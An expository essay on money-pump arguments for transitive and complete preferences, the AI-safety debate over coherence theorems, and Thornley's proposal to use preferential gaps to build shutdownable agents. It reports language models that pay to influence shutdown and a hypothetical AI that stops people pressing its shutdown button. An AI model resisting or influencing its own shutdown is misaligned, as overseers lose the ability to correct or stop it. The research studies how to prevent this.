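*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic preferences. As Gustafsson presents the defence, the agent follows a rule of self-regulation instead of simple backward induction. Where possible, it avoids any choice that could lead to a result it wouldn't have picked from all those available. The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes only A− from the set of A, A−, B and C, so the agent refuses the opening offer and the exploiter never gets the fee.

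Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies, and shows that refusing A− is irrational for anyone with these preferences who can predict their own rational choices. Ahmed answers that the agent still avoids exploitation, even if backward induction shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because he is asking whether the preferences are rational, not whether they lose the agent money. This seems right, but it changes the objection to the agent, which has now done nothing worse than settle for B when it could have had A−.

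Gustafsson also describes a pump that works against self-regulation. A lottery will give the agent A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter first asks for a small fee to go away. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the draw and then offers an option the agent prefers for double the fee: C if it drew A, A if it drew B, and B if it drew C. The fees are small enough that the agent would accept any of these swaps. The agent therefore faces an equal chance of A, B and C whether or not it refuses the first offer, but refusing doubles the fee. Self-regulation can't help, because the agent would choose neither result if it could have the lottery for free. Since it prefers the smaller fee, it pays the exploiter to go away.

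This argument also needs the premise that an agent prefers a lottery to one that offers the same prizes with the same probabilities at a higher cost. An agent with circular preferences has a reason to reject this premise, even though it sounds undeniable. Whatever the draw, refusing the first offer leaves the agent with something it prefers to what it would otherwise have. If it draws A, for example, it ends up with C minus the double fee, which it prefers to A. An agent that compares lotteries draw by draw, as in regret theory, would therefore refuse. Gustafsson notes that circular preferences make these two ways of comparing lotteries conflict, and he counts this as another objection to such preferences.

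#### Whether paying is irrational

Someone could defend the agent's payment in the Upfront Money Pump. The agent can't secure A at the first offer, because it can't make its later self refuse C, so A− is the best it can get. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, which are why the agent can't keep A.

Gustafsson discusses a deeper objection from Johanna Thoma. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get what it then most prefers among the results still open. Criticising the whole sequence of choices makes sense if the agent aims to do well by its preferences over the results that were open at the start. Thoma argues that neither aim, taken as a standard, supports both parts of the argument, and that the two can conflict for an agent whose preferences violate expected utility theory.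 Her target is a principle that is stronger than Unexploitability and requires agents to follow whichever plan they would choose in a direct choice between all plans. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both standards, since they never conflict for agents who satisfy expected utility theory. If other preferences force an agent to violate one of them, that is the argument's intended conclusion. But this reply works only against someone who already accepts both standards, because a defender of cycles who cares only about the results still open has no reason to regret the payment.

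The argument may also prove too much. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent an infinite series of swaps, each of which adds a little money to A. The agent can stop at any time and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every swap, it has to return all the money and pay a fee. Someone who just prefers more money to less seems bound to accept each offer, and so to end up with A−, which is A minus the fee. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require accepting every offer. If it did, the agent would foresee at the first offer that it would end up with A−, and would refuse.

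He admits he has only a sketch of what the agent should do instead. Wherever the agent stops, it gives up a larger gain. So a pump argument can treat paying for what one already had as a sign of irrationality, but not giving up a sure gain. This matters because agents with circular preferences gave up a sure gain in an earlier set-up by Rabinowicz, but didn't have to pay.

#### Small prices and unlikely offers

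Without the premise about prices, an agent could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything. The fee can be anything the agent cares about, not only money. But some things have a smallest unit, as money does in its smallest coin, and an agent might prefer X to Y by so little that even one unit is too much to pay. Gustafsson proposes charging a small *chance* of losing a unit instead. The exploiter then gains only occasionally, but still risks nothing.

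One objection to Preferential Invulnerability, which Gustafsson attributes to Richard Pettigrew, is that an agent may think it is unlikely ever to meet such an exploiter. Edward's *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* gives an example. A princess will have to choose between two of three princes, and decides to take whichever is more likely to win a boxing match. A has won all ten of his matches against B, B all ten of his against C, and C all ten of his against A. Her preferences are circular, but she will choose only once, from one pair.

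Gustafsson replies that being rational shouldn't be a matter of luck, so an agent's preferences are already at fault if they would make it act irrationally in some other situation. He says explicitly that his argument doesn't aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. Predicting how much an agent will actually lose because of a cycle therefore requires knowing what offers it will face and whether it looks ahead.

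### Sticking to a plan

Decision-Tree Separability conflicts with *resolute choice*, the policy of adopting a plan and following it even when one would otherwise choose differently. In the Upfront Money Pump, a resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps A.

To do this it has to refuse C at the last offer, when A and C are the only results left and it prefers C. The other ways to avoid the fee involve a similar choice:

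| Final result | Offer it refused | Preference it went against |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | C ≻ A |
| C | B | B ≻ C |
| B | A− | A− ≻ B |

An agent that ends up with anything other than A− has turned down an offer that it prefers to what it gets. So an agent with cyclic preferences must either pay or, at some point, knowingly settle for something it likes less than what the exploiter is offering. This seems right whether or not we call either choice irrational.

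Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to refuse C. A defender of resolute choice can say that the plan is worth following because it leads to A, while without a plan the agent would have ended up with A−. According to Gustafsson, this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it at the last offer, when the alternative to A is C rather than A−.

Other versions of resolute choice try to avoid acting against a preference. In one version, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers A to everything else. The agent then escapes the money pump, but only by giving up its circular preferences, and the argument's conclusion is that it should give them up. In another version, adopting the plan makes the agent unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option that the original problem didn't include, that of binding itself to the plan.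 If we add this option, the exploiter can attach a cost to it that makes it less attractive than paying the fee.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that these arguments assume an agent that cares only about where it ends up, not how it got there. An agent that cares about keeping to its plan might prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it". By keeping to the plan, it then follows its preferences throughout, but whether we may describe its options this way depends on which differences it is rational to care about. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it no longer apply, because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it. Many people do value keeping their resolutions, so this is one of the more contestable steps in the argument.

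A program that always returns C when offered A and C can't be resolute. To keep A in the Upfront Money Pump, it would have to return A from that same pair after certain earlier offers, and a single preference relation over A, B and C would no longer describe its choices.

### Defending the circle

Defenders of cycles usually start from cases where there is a good reason for each preference. Edward quotes an example in which Thoma has to choose between three apartments she can afford.

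| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Davidson and colleagues allowed that the reasons for each preference in a circle might be good, but argued that they could never justify the whole set, because the set leaves no rational choice among the three options.

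Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) is harder to dismiss. In Edward's version, a medical device applies an electric current to a patient, with settings from 0 to 1000. The patient can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, and each day he receives £10,000 if he moves up by one. He always accepts. But if he could choose between setting 0 with no money and setting 1000 with all £10 million, he would choose 0. His preferences form a cycle of 1,001 options:

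1000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0 ≻ 1000

Refusing £10,000 to avoid a change he can't feel seems foolish, and so does accepting agony for any amount of money. One response is that, like the coffee drinker, he can tell some neighbouring settings apart indirectly, because one feels different from 0 and the other doesn't. This gives him a reason to care about at least one step, though perhaps not enough reason to turn down £10,000.

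Gustafsson holds that the pump shows that preferences like these are irrational. Suppose the patient is at 0, and someone offers to leave him there for a small fee. If he refuses, he is offered setting 1000 with all the money, then 999 with £10,000 less, and so on down to setting 1. The first offer he accepts is final. He would accept setting 1 if he got that far, so he would accept setting 2 before it, and by the same reasoning he would accept setting 1000. Since he prefers 0 to 1000 even after the fee, he pays the fee to stay at 0.

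Paying seems wise, much like paying someone to remove a temptation. But it is strange that he needs to pay, when he could stay at 0 for free by refusing every offer. A defender can say that he should resolve to refuse and accept that he will then be acting against a preference. Someone who finds all 1,001 of his preferences reasonable may well think it easier to give up Decision-Tree Separability than to call any of those preferences irrational.

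### Strict cycles only

If the Upfront Money Pump works, it shows that rational preferences are acyclic, but not that they are transitive, because it relies on a strict preference at every step.

Suppose an agent has the weak cycle A ≻ B ~ C ~ A and likes C at least as much as A−. When offered C, the agent is indifferent and may take C or keep A. Refusing B therefore leads to A or C. Both are at least as good as B, and A is better, so the agent has good reason to refuse B. Refusing A− then also leads to A or C, and since neither is worse than A−, the agent has no need to pay.

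If the agent's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A, it again might keep A at the last offer. Since it prefers A to B, it need not accept B when the exploiter offers it, and the rest of the argument doesn't follow. Gustafsson needs further premises to turn such ties into strict preferences, and different ones for agents with gaps in their preferences.

None of this matters for a program that strictly ranks every pair of different options, because any failure of transitivity in such a program produces a strict cycle. The argument therefore covers every such program that isn't transitive, including the circular one.

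## Whether preferential gaps can be exploited

The cautious program, which compares flats on rent and commute, has gaps in its preferences but no cycles, so the Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on it. Another series of offers might work. Let A− be flat A with a fee of 10 added to the rent. The program prefers A to A−. Flat B is cheaper but further from work, and the program doesn't rank it against either of them.

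Suppose the program has A. An exploiter offers to swap it for B and, if the program accepts, then offers to swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against the program's preferences, but if it accepts both, it has paid 10 for the flat it started with. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

| B for A | A− for B | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | no offer | A |
| accept | refuse | B |
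| accept | accept | A− |

As before, this couldn't happen with ties and transitive preferences.

But nothing requires the program to accept either offer. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to accept every step, and *permitting* if rationality only allows it. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing, because rationality requires an agent with circular preferences to pay. The single-souring pump is permitting, because the program may keep A or stop at B. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, it pays only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time it stops at B, and the exploiter has traded B for A without collecting a fee.

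### The choice at fault

An agent that accepts both swaps knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free, which Gustafsson considers irrational. He assumes that if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational. Decision-Tree Separability rules out the second choice, because only A− and B are left by then and the agent prefers neither to the other, so the first choice must be irrational.

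Gustafsson also assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent would have stopped at B. The resulting rule, which he calls *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*, is that an agent that can have X should not move on to a choice between Y and a souring of X unless it prefers Y to the souring. An agent that follows this rule keeps A and so avoids the single-souring pump.

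The rule seems too strict for an agent that knows how it breaks ties. If it is certain that it would choose B over A−, swapping A for B seems harmless. Gustafsson replies that certainty makes no difference because his argument assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs. The objection would work if departing from its usual way of breaking ties were irrational for the agent, but Decision-Tree Separability implies that it isn't. Someone who finds the swap harmless therefore has a reason to doubt that principle.

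### The Precaution Money Pump

A cautious agent is the target of Gustafsson's next pump. Let A−− be flat A with a fee of 20, and B− be flat B with a fee of 10. The program still has a gap between every version of A and every version of B. It starts with A, and the exploiter offers to exchange it for A−, then A−−, then B, then B−. Accepting any offer ends the series, and an agent that refuses all four keeps A. We can work backwards from the last offer:

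| Offer | Result of accepting | Possible results of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B− | B− | A | either |
| B | B | A or B− | accept |
| A−− | A−− | B | either |
| A− | A− | A−− or B | accept |

The agent has no preference at the last offer, so it might take B−. Refusing B could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. Precaution requires the agent to accept B. The agent would then choose between A−− and B, and might take either. Refusing A− could therefore lead to A−−, with its double fee, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. So the agent accepts A− and pays 10, although it could have kept A for free.

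Gustafsson can defend this result without assuming that the agent trusts itself after an irrational choice. Suppose the agent could reach the offer of B− without having chosen irrationally. It might then take B−, so precaution would have required it to accept B earlier, which is a contradiction. Suppose instead that it could reach the offer of B without having chosen irrationally. It would accept B, so it could rationally have accepted or refused A−−, and precaution would have required it to accept A− at the start. This is also a contradiction, so if the agent reaches the offer of A−−, rationality requires it to accept. Since it prefers A− to A−−, it can't rationally refuse A−.

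The fee can also be large. If the gaps persist when the options differ by small amounts of money, the exploiter can arrange a long series of such pumps, each with a slightly smaller payment than the last, and begin by offering to leave in exchange for a large sum.

Like the argument against cycles, this one assumes backward induction, Unexploitability, Decision-Tree Separability and Preferential Invulnerability. It doesn't need the premise that every strict preference has a price, because Gustafsson's two conditions on gaps, Weak Insensitivity to Souring and Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, supply the soured options. The new premises are the ones behind precaution:

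- *The Irrationality of Single Sourings.* Passing up X to reach a later choice, and then choosing a souring of X, is an irrational series of choices.
- *Rational Decomposition.* An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational.
- *Future-Choice Independence.* Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

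Critics mainly reject Decision-Tree Separability. The program pays the first fee only because it might otherwise pay a bigger one later, and it could avoid this by keeping a record of what it has refused.

### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that an agent with preferential gaps should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the single-souring pump, an agent that has given up A for B can't then take A−, so it keeps B. The rule doesn't require it to go against any preference, because it has no preference between A− and B.

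In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that has refused A− can't accept A−−, and one that has refused B can't accept B−. Refusing A− can therefore lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so precaution now requires the agent to refuse the first fee, and it ends up with A or B without paying anything. Again, it never has to refuse something it prefers to what it keeps.

Thornley gives a general argument that the rule never conflicts with a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because the agent prefers A to B, but the agent also prefers B to C. By transitivity, it prefers A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. But then the agent would have foreseen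 this choice and wouldn't have turned down A.

Agents with circular preferences can't use this rule to avoid exploitation without going against a preference. In the Upfront Money Pump, the rule excludes C because C is worse than B, which the agent has already refused. The agent avoids the fee but, like a resolute agent, has to go against its preference for C over A.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the *Conservative Approach*, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He agrees that this policy would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it, but he sees no reason why rationality would. Suppose an agent plans to keep A and reaches the choice between A and B−. It didn't plan to take B− because it could have had B instead. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson thinks choosing B− is no longer irrational.

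This reply is reasonable if the question is what rationality requires. It matters less to whether an agent with gaps will lose money, since the agent can follow the rule even if rationality doesn't require it. Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach by itself doesn't violate Decision-Tree Separability. The violation comes from the claim that doing anything else is irrational.

#### Whether the rule completes the preferences

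Some people object that an agent that always chooses B over A− after giving up A has in effect come to prefer B to A−. Thornley accepts this if preferring B just means reliably choosing it. On a more demanding definition, an agent that prefers B to A− would also take any opportunity to make B more likely and A− less likely, and the rule doesn't require the agent to do that.

When offered A− and B, the agent may choose either if it hasn't given up A, but it must choose B if it has just swapped A away. Its choice from this pair therefore depends on its history, and we can't describe all its choices with one preference relation over A, A− and B. Someone who objects to this is relying on something like Decision-Tree Separability. A program that someone resets before every offer can't follow the rule.

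### Trading only for improvements

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a simpler rule, under which the agent accepts a swap only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This is Bewley's inertia applied to a series of trades. The rule protects the agent from both pumps. The agent refuses every offer and keeps A, because A is at least as good as A− and A−−, and the agent has no preference between A and either version of B.

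The rule fails when the agent can reach an improvement only through an option it can't compare with what it has. Suppose the exploiter offers B for A and then A+ for B, where A+ is flat A with its rent cut to 880. The agent refuses B because B isn't an improvement on A, so it keeps A and never reaches A+. It misses a sure gain, though it doesn't pay for something it could have kept for free.

Thornley's *Caprice Rule* avoids this by having the agent consider future choices as well as past ones. The agent shouldn't follow a series of choices that leads to X if another available series leads to something it strictly prefers to X. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. Here the rule excludes keeping A, because A+ is available, but allows the agent to end up with B or A+. In the Precaution Money Pump, it allows only A and B.

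Wentworth objects that real agents often don't know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley replies that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose an agent that takes B has a 50% chance of being offered A+, and would accept the offer with probability p. Taking B then gives it A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise, and it can compare this lottery with A. If the agent has no idea that anyone might offer A+, Thornley doubts that missing it is a mistake, any more than it is a mistake not to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

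Wentworth and David Lorell also argue that agents with gaps have a reason to complete their preferences. If an agent doesn't look ahead, its designer might commit it in advance to choosing B over A, so that it can later get A+. Thornley answers that this helps only if some opportunities are more likely than others. Suppose that either choosing B will lead to an offer of A+ or choosing A will lead to an offer of B+, with equal probability. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the improvement with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for any p. If the probabilities are instead 60% for A+ and 40% for B+, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 40%. An agent that knows which offer is coming and follows the Caprice Rule never misses the improvement, so foresight would help more than commitment.

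### Petersen's proof

In *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, Sami Petersen proves more general results of this kind. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, more strongly, *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. He requires only that preferences be strongly acyclic, so they may be intransitive as well as incomplete.

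His choice rule builds on the philosopher Richard Bradley's *strong maximality*, which first eliminates any option that is strictly worse than another, and then any option tied with an eliminated one. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, but doesn't compare A+ with B. An ordinary maximality rule allows both A+ and B. Strong maximality eliminates A because A+ is better, and then B because it is tied with A.

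Petersen adds a condition about the past. At each point, the agent picks a plan that its preferences allow and that wasn't previously strictly worse than another allowed plan. He calls this rule *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. He proves that an agent following the rule is opportunistic if it knows the whole series of choices it will face, whether it picks a new plan at each step or uses backward induction. Without the added condition, strong maximality with backward induction doesn't guarantee this.

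The results extend to uncertainty. If the agent picks a new plan at each step, they require that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. With backward induction, even this restriction is unnecessary. (Petersen's results don't contradict Gustafsson's argument, because Petersen gives the agent a rule under which it can refuse the options that Gustafsson thinks it might choose.)

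Petersen also asks whether his rule eventually makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, a process he calls *trammelling*. He and Eric Chen liken the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay to water when it set off.

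If the agent later discovers choices it hadn't foreseen, its past refusals can restrict what it does next, but Petersen proves that this can happen only if those choices include new options. Even then, suppose the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable only when they belong to the same group, where all options are comparable. The agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. The versions of A and the versions of B form two groups, so the agent can still choose either of at least two options, however many fees and discounts it has met.

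One commenter objects that this only moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks one of several permissible plans and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies that we should ask which plans were permissible before the agent chose. His reply seems right if we want to know whether gaps make the agent lose anything. But the commenter is worried about an AI system that arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then tries to stop people from pressing it. The fact that the system could have picked another plan does little to address that worry.

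### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity takes completeness as already established. Transitivity can fail in four ways, and he deals with them separately.

| Pattern | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | the Upfront Money Pump |
| A ≽ B ≽ C, with a gap between A and C | completeness |
| A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A | an argument that turns ties into strict preferences |
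| A ≻ B ~ C ~ A | an argument that turns ties into strict preferences |

If the argument for completeness fails, nothing rules out the second pattern. A different pump might target an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C and a gap between A and C. The agent first chooses between A and C. If it takes C, an exploiter offers B for a penny, and then A for another penny, so the agent would end up with A minus two pence. But an agent that looks ahead knows that taking C leads to this outcome, so it takes A at the start.

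Even the weaker claim that *strict* preference is transitive depends on completeness in Gustafsson's treatment. For the pattern A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A, he sweetens C slightly and assumes that the sweetened C isn't worse than A. He then needs completeness to conclude that it is at least as preferred as A.

#### Strong acyclicity

Gustafsson's arguments for strong acyclicity do not rely on completeness. They turn any cycle that contains a strict preference into a strict cycle and then use the Upfront Money Pump or a longer version of it.

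One method sours options to break ties. Suppose A ≻ B ~ C ~ A. We can choose a souring A− with A ≻ A− ≻ B. Since C ~ A and A ≻ A−, Gustafsson assumes that C ≻ A−. We can then choose C− with C ≻ C− ≻ A−, and the same assumption gives B ≻ C−, because B ~ C. The result is a strict cycle:

B ≻ C− ≻ A− ≻ B

The assumption that souring breaks ties is a special case of transitivity, so someone who rejects transitivity may reject it too. Gustafsson considers a person who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. He replies that such indifference behaves like a gap, so a version of the Precaution Money Pump would exploit it. That reply won't convince someone who thinks that remembering past refusals makes the pump harmless.

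His other method doesn't need the assumption. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, each with some positive probability, and consider three gambles:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | C |
| Second gamble | B | C | A |
| Third gamble | C | A | B |

The first gamble beats the second in event 1, where it gives A instead of B, and ties with it in the other two events. Similarly, the second beats the third in event 3, and the third beats the first in event 2. Gustafsson assumes that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good in every event and better in some event with positive probability. The preferences then form a strict cycle, which the Upfront Money Pump can exploit.

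This argument doesn't work on the cautious program if we record its refusals to choose as gaps, because it then regards neither A nor B as at least as good as the other. If we record them as ties, its preferences aren't strongly acyclic and the argument applies. Gaps are therefore easier to defend than the corresponding ties.

Someone can accept the argument for strong acyclicity and reject the one for completeness. On a finite set of options, strong acyclicity is enough for a one-way utility, but an ordinary utility function also needs completeness.

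### The dispute about coherence theorems

This gap in the money-pump arguments matters in AI safety, where researchers have often cited "coherence theorems". They usually take these theorems to show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse in some respect it cares about and better in none. They reason that capable AI systems would avoid such strategies, so we should expect these systems to behave like expected utility maximisers, with reasons to acquire power and resist shutdown.

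In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem shows that an agent without an expected utility representation is liable to choose dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give conditions under which an agent's preferences have such a representation, but they don't deal with losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy avoids being strictly dominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley said that money-pump arguments don't establish the claim either, because they need premises that someone can reasonably reject.

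Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, replied that he could complete the theorem himself. He argued that an agent with circular preferences will pay a penny for each swap, and that an agent with no preference between two options will let him swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump. Thornley answered that the argument about circular preferences establishes acyclicity, not transitivity, and that an agent with no preference between two options will object to completing the pump if it remembers what it has turned down.

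Yudkowsky also said that what matters is whether an agent makes choices that are worse by its own standards, not whether a utility representation exists. He pointed out that nobody can exploit a rock, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley's example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between each of them and B. Unlike a rock, this agent has preferences and can act on them, and it can avoid losses by following his rule.

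Another commenter argued that Thornley had replaced one assumption with several, since his agent needs foresight and a special policy. The commenter added that an agent with one gap hardly differs from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley accepted the first point and replied to the second that an agent can have any number of gaps. He also allowed that the most powerful agents people build may well be close to expected utility maximisers. He objected to the further claim that these arguments would make a powerful agent with gaps likely to become a maximiser later.

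Thornley seems right about the theorems. An agent with preferential gaps can still lose money if it lacks foresight or memory. The arguments therefore give designers a reason to add foresight or memory, or to complete the agent's preferences, but they don't show which of these will happen.

### Using gaps to allow shutdown

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains the theorem that motivates this proposal. Suppose an agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, including transitivity and backward induction, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, and it will press the button if it has the opposite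 preference. It will leave the button alone only if it has neither preference.

If shutting down and staying on were tied in an agent's preferences, a slightly better result from staying on would break the tie. Thornley therefore proposes *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is a possible course of events up to shutdown. Suppose an agent collects coins and can run for either two steps or five. Under POST, it prefers more coins to fewer when the trajectories are the same length, but has no preference between any two-step trajectory and any five-step one. Adding a coin to the five-step trajectory doesn't create a preference, so the lack of preference is a gap rather than a tie.

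In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. It therefore has no reason to accept a worse outcome at each length in order to delay shutdown.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches similar conclusions. It models shutdown as a game in which a person sends a machine their preferences and an instruction about whether to switch off.

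#### Training agents to have gaps

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) train such agents by rewarding them less when they repeat a trajectory length they have already chosen. The best policy is then to vary the length at random and collect as much as possible at whatever length results. Simple agents learned to do both in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares.

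Thornley and colleagues interpret the random choice of length as a lack of preference. But as with the cautious program, we need to sweeten one of the trajectories to tell a gap from a tie.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) extend the method to larger neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They measure *neutrality* by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths, and *usefulness* by the share of the available reward it collects at each length. On new gridworlds, agents trained this way were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm.

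They also tested language models in a setting that differed from training and let the models pay to influence when shutdown happened. In one version of the work, the average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. In another version, with four models, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain from influencing it. The training clearly changes what the models do, but a model that influences shutdown with probability 0.30 is still far from an agent that never pays to do so.

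Thornley has acknowledged another difficulty: an agent may not try to keep its gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to avoid a change that would make it choose Y. If it has a gap between X and Y, coming to prefer X would only lead it to choose something it already finds acceptable. It could therefore let its gaps close and lose the feature that was supposed to make it safe to switch off.

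#### What the gaps cost

Thorstad's main objection is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect ten. A neutral agent that picks between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, gets 5.5 coins on average, while one that always presses the button gets ten. Both get the maximum score for usefulness as Cullen and colleagues define it, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. If the button led to a thousand coins instead of ten, the loss would be much larger, but the neutral agent would behave the same way.

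Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. A defender can also say that we should expect the loss, since an agent that always takes the extra time when doing so is beneficial will avoid shutdown. But sometimes people want an agent to keep working, and POST doesn't distinguish those cases from the dangerous ones.

Thorstad also doubts that such a drastic measure is necessary, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, and then want to stop, because it cares about the request or takes it as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Gaps would be unnecessary if we could rely on AI systems to respond this way, but Thornley's proposal is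 meant for cases where we can't.

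## How often people and machines show cycles and gaps

The circular program always gives the same answer to the same question, so three questions are enough to reveal its cycle. But a person offered the same two gambles twenty times may choose one gamble twelve times and the other eight times. We need to know what such varying answers can show before we ask how common cyclic preferences are.

### Cycles in the averages

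Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two places to choose from. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each in 20 of the 30 meetings when he offers that pair, so her majority choices form a cycle.

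She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. She teaches next to A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays. From closest to furthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Each ranking is transitive, but together they produce a cycle, just as the three voters' rankings did under majority rule.

So we can't tell whether someone's preferences are transitive just by checking her majority choices. A better test is whether her answers could all have come from strict rankings, even if she switches between them. Any strict ranking of three options agrees with at least one and at most two of the answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If every answer comes from such a ranking, the probabilities of these three answers must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Psychologists call this the *triangle inequality*. The advisor passes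 because her probabilities add up to exactly 2, while the circular program's add up to 3.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Another advisor picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, but the probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them.

Even this doesn't show that his preferences are cyclic. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that the same three percentages can come from a person who always ranks the options A, B, C but makes mistakes 10% of the time on the first two questions and 30% on the third. A test for cycles therefore has to allow for both changing preferences and mistakes, and researchers disagree about how to do this.

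### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment used five gambles, each of which pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed participants the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference in chances between a and e and choose the better chance. Their preferences would then form the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a.

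Tversky wanted to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are, so he selected people who seemed likely to have them. In a preliminary session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually took e over a. Over the next five weeks, these eight chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They had to pick one gamble each time and could not answer that they were indifferent.

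Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity afterwards, the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One had just described choosing by the prize when the chances were close and by the chances when they weren't, which is the rule that produces the cycle.

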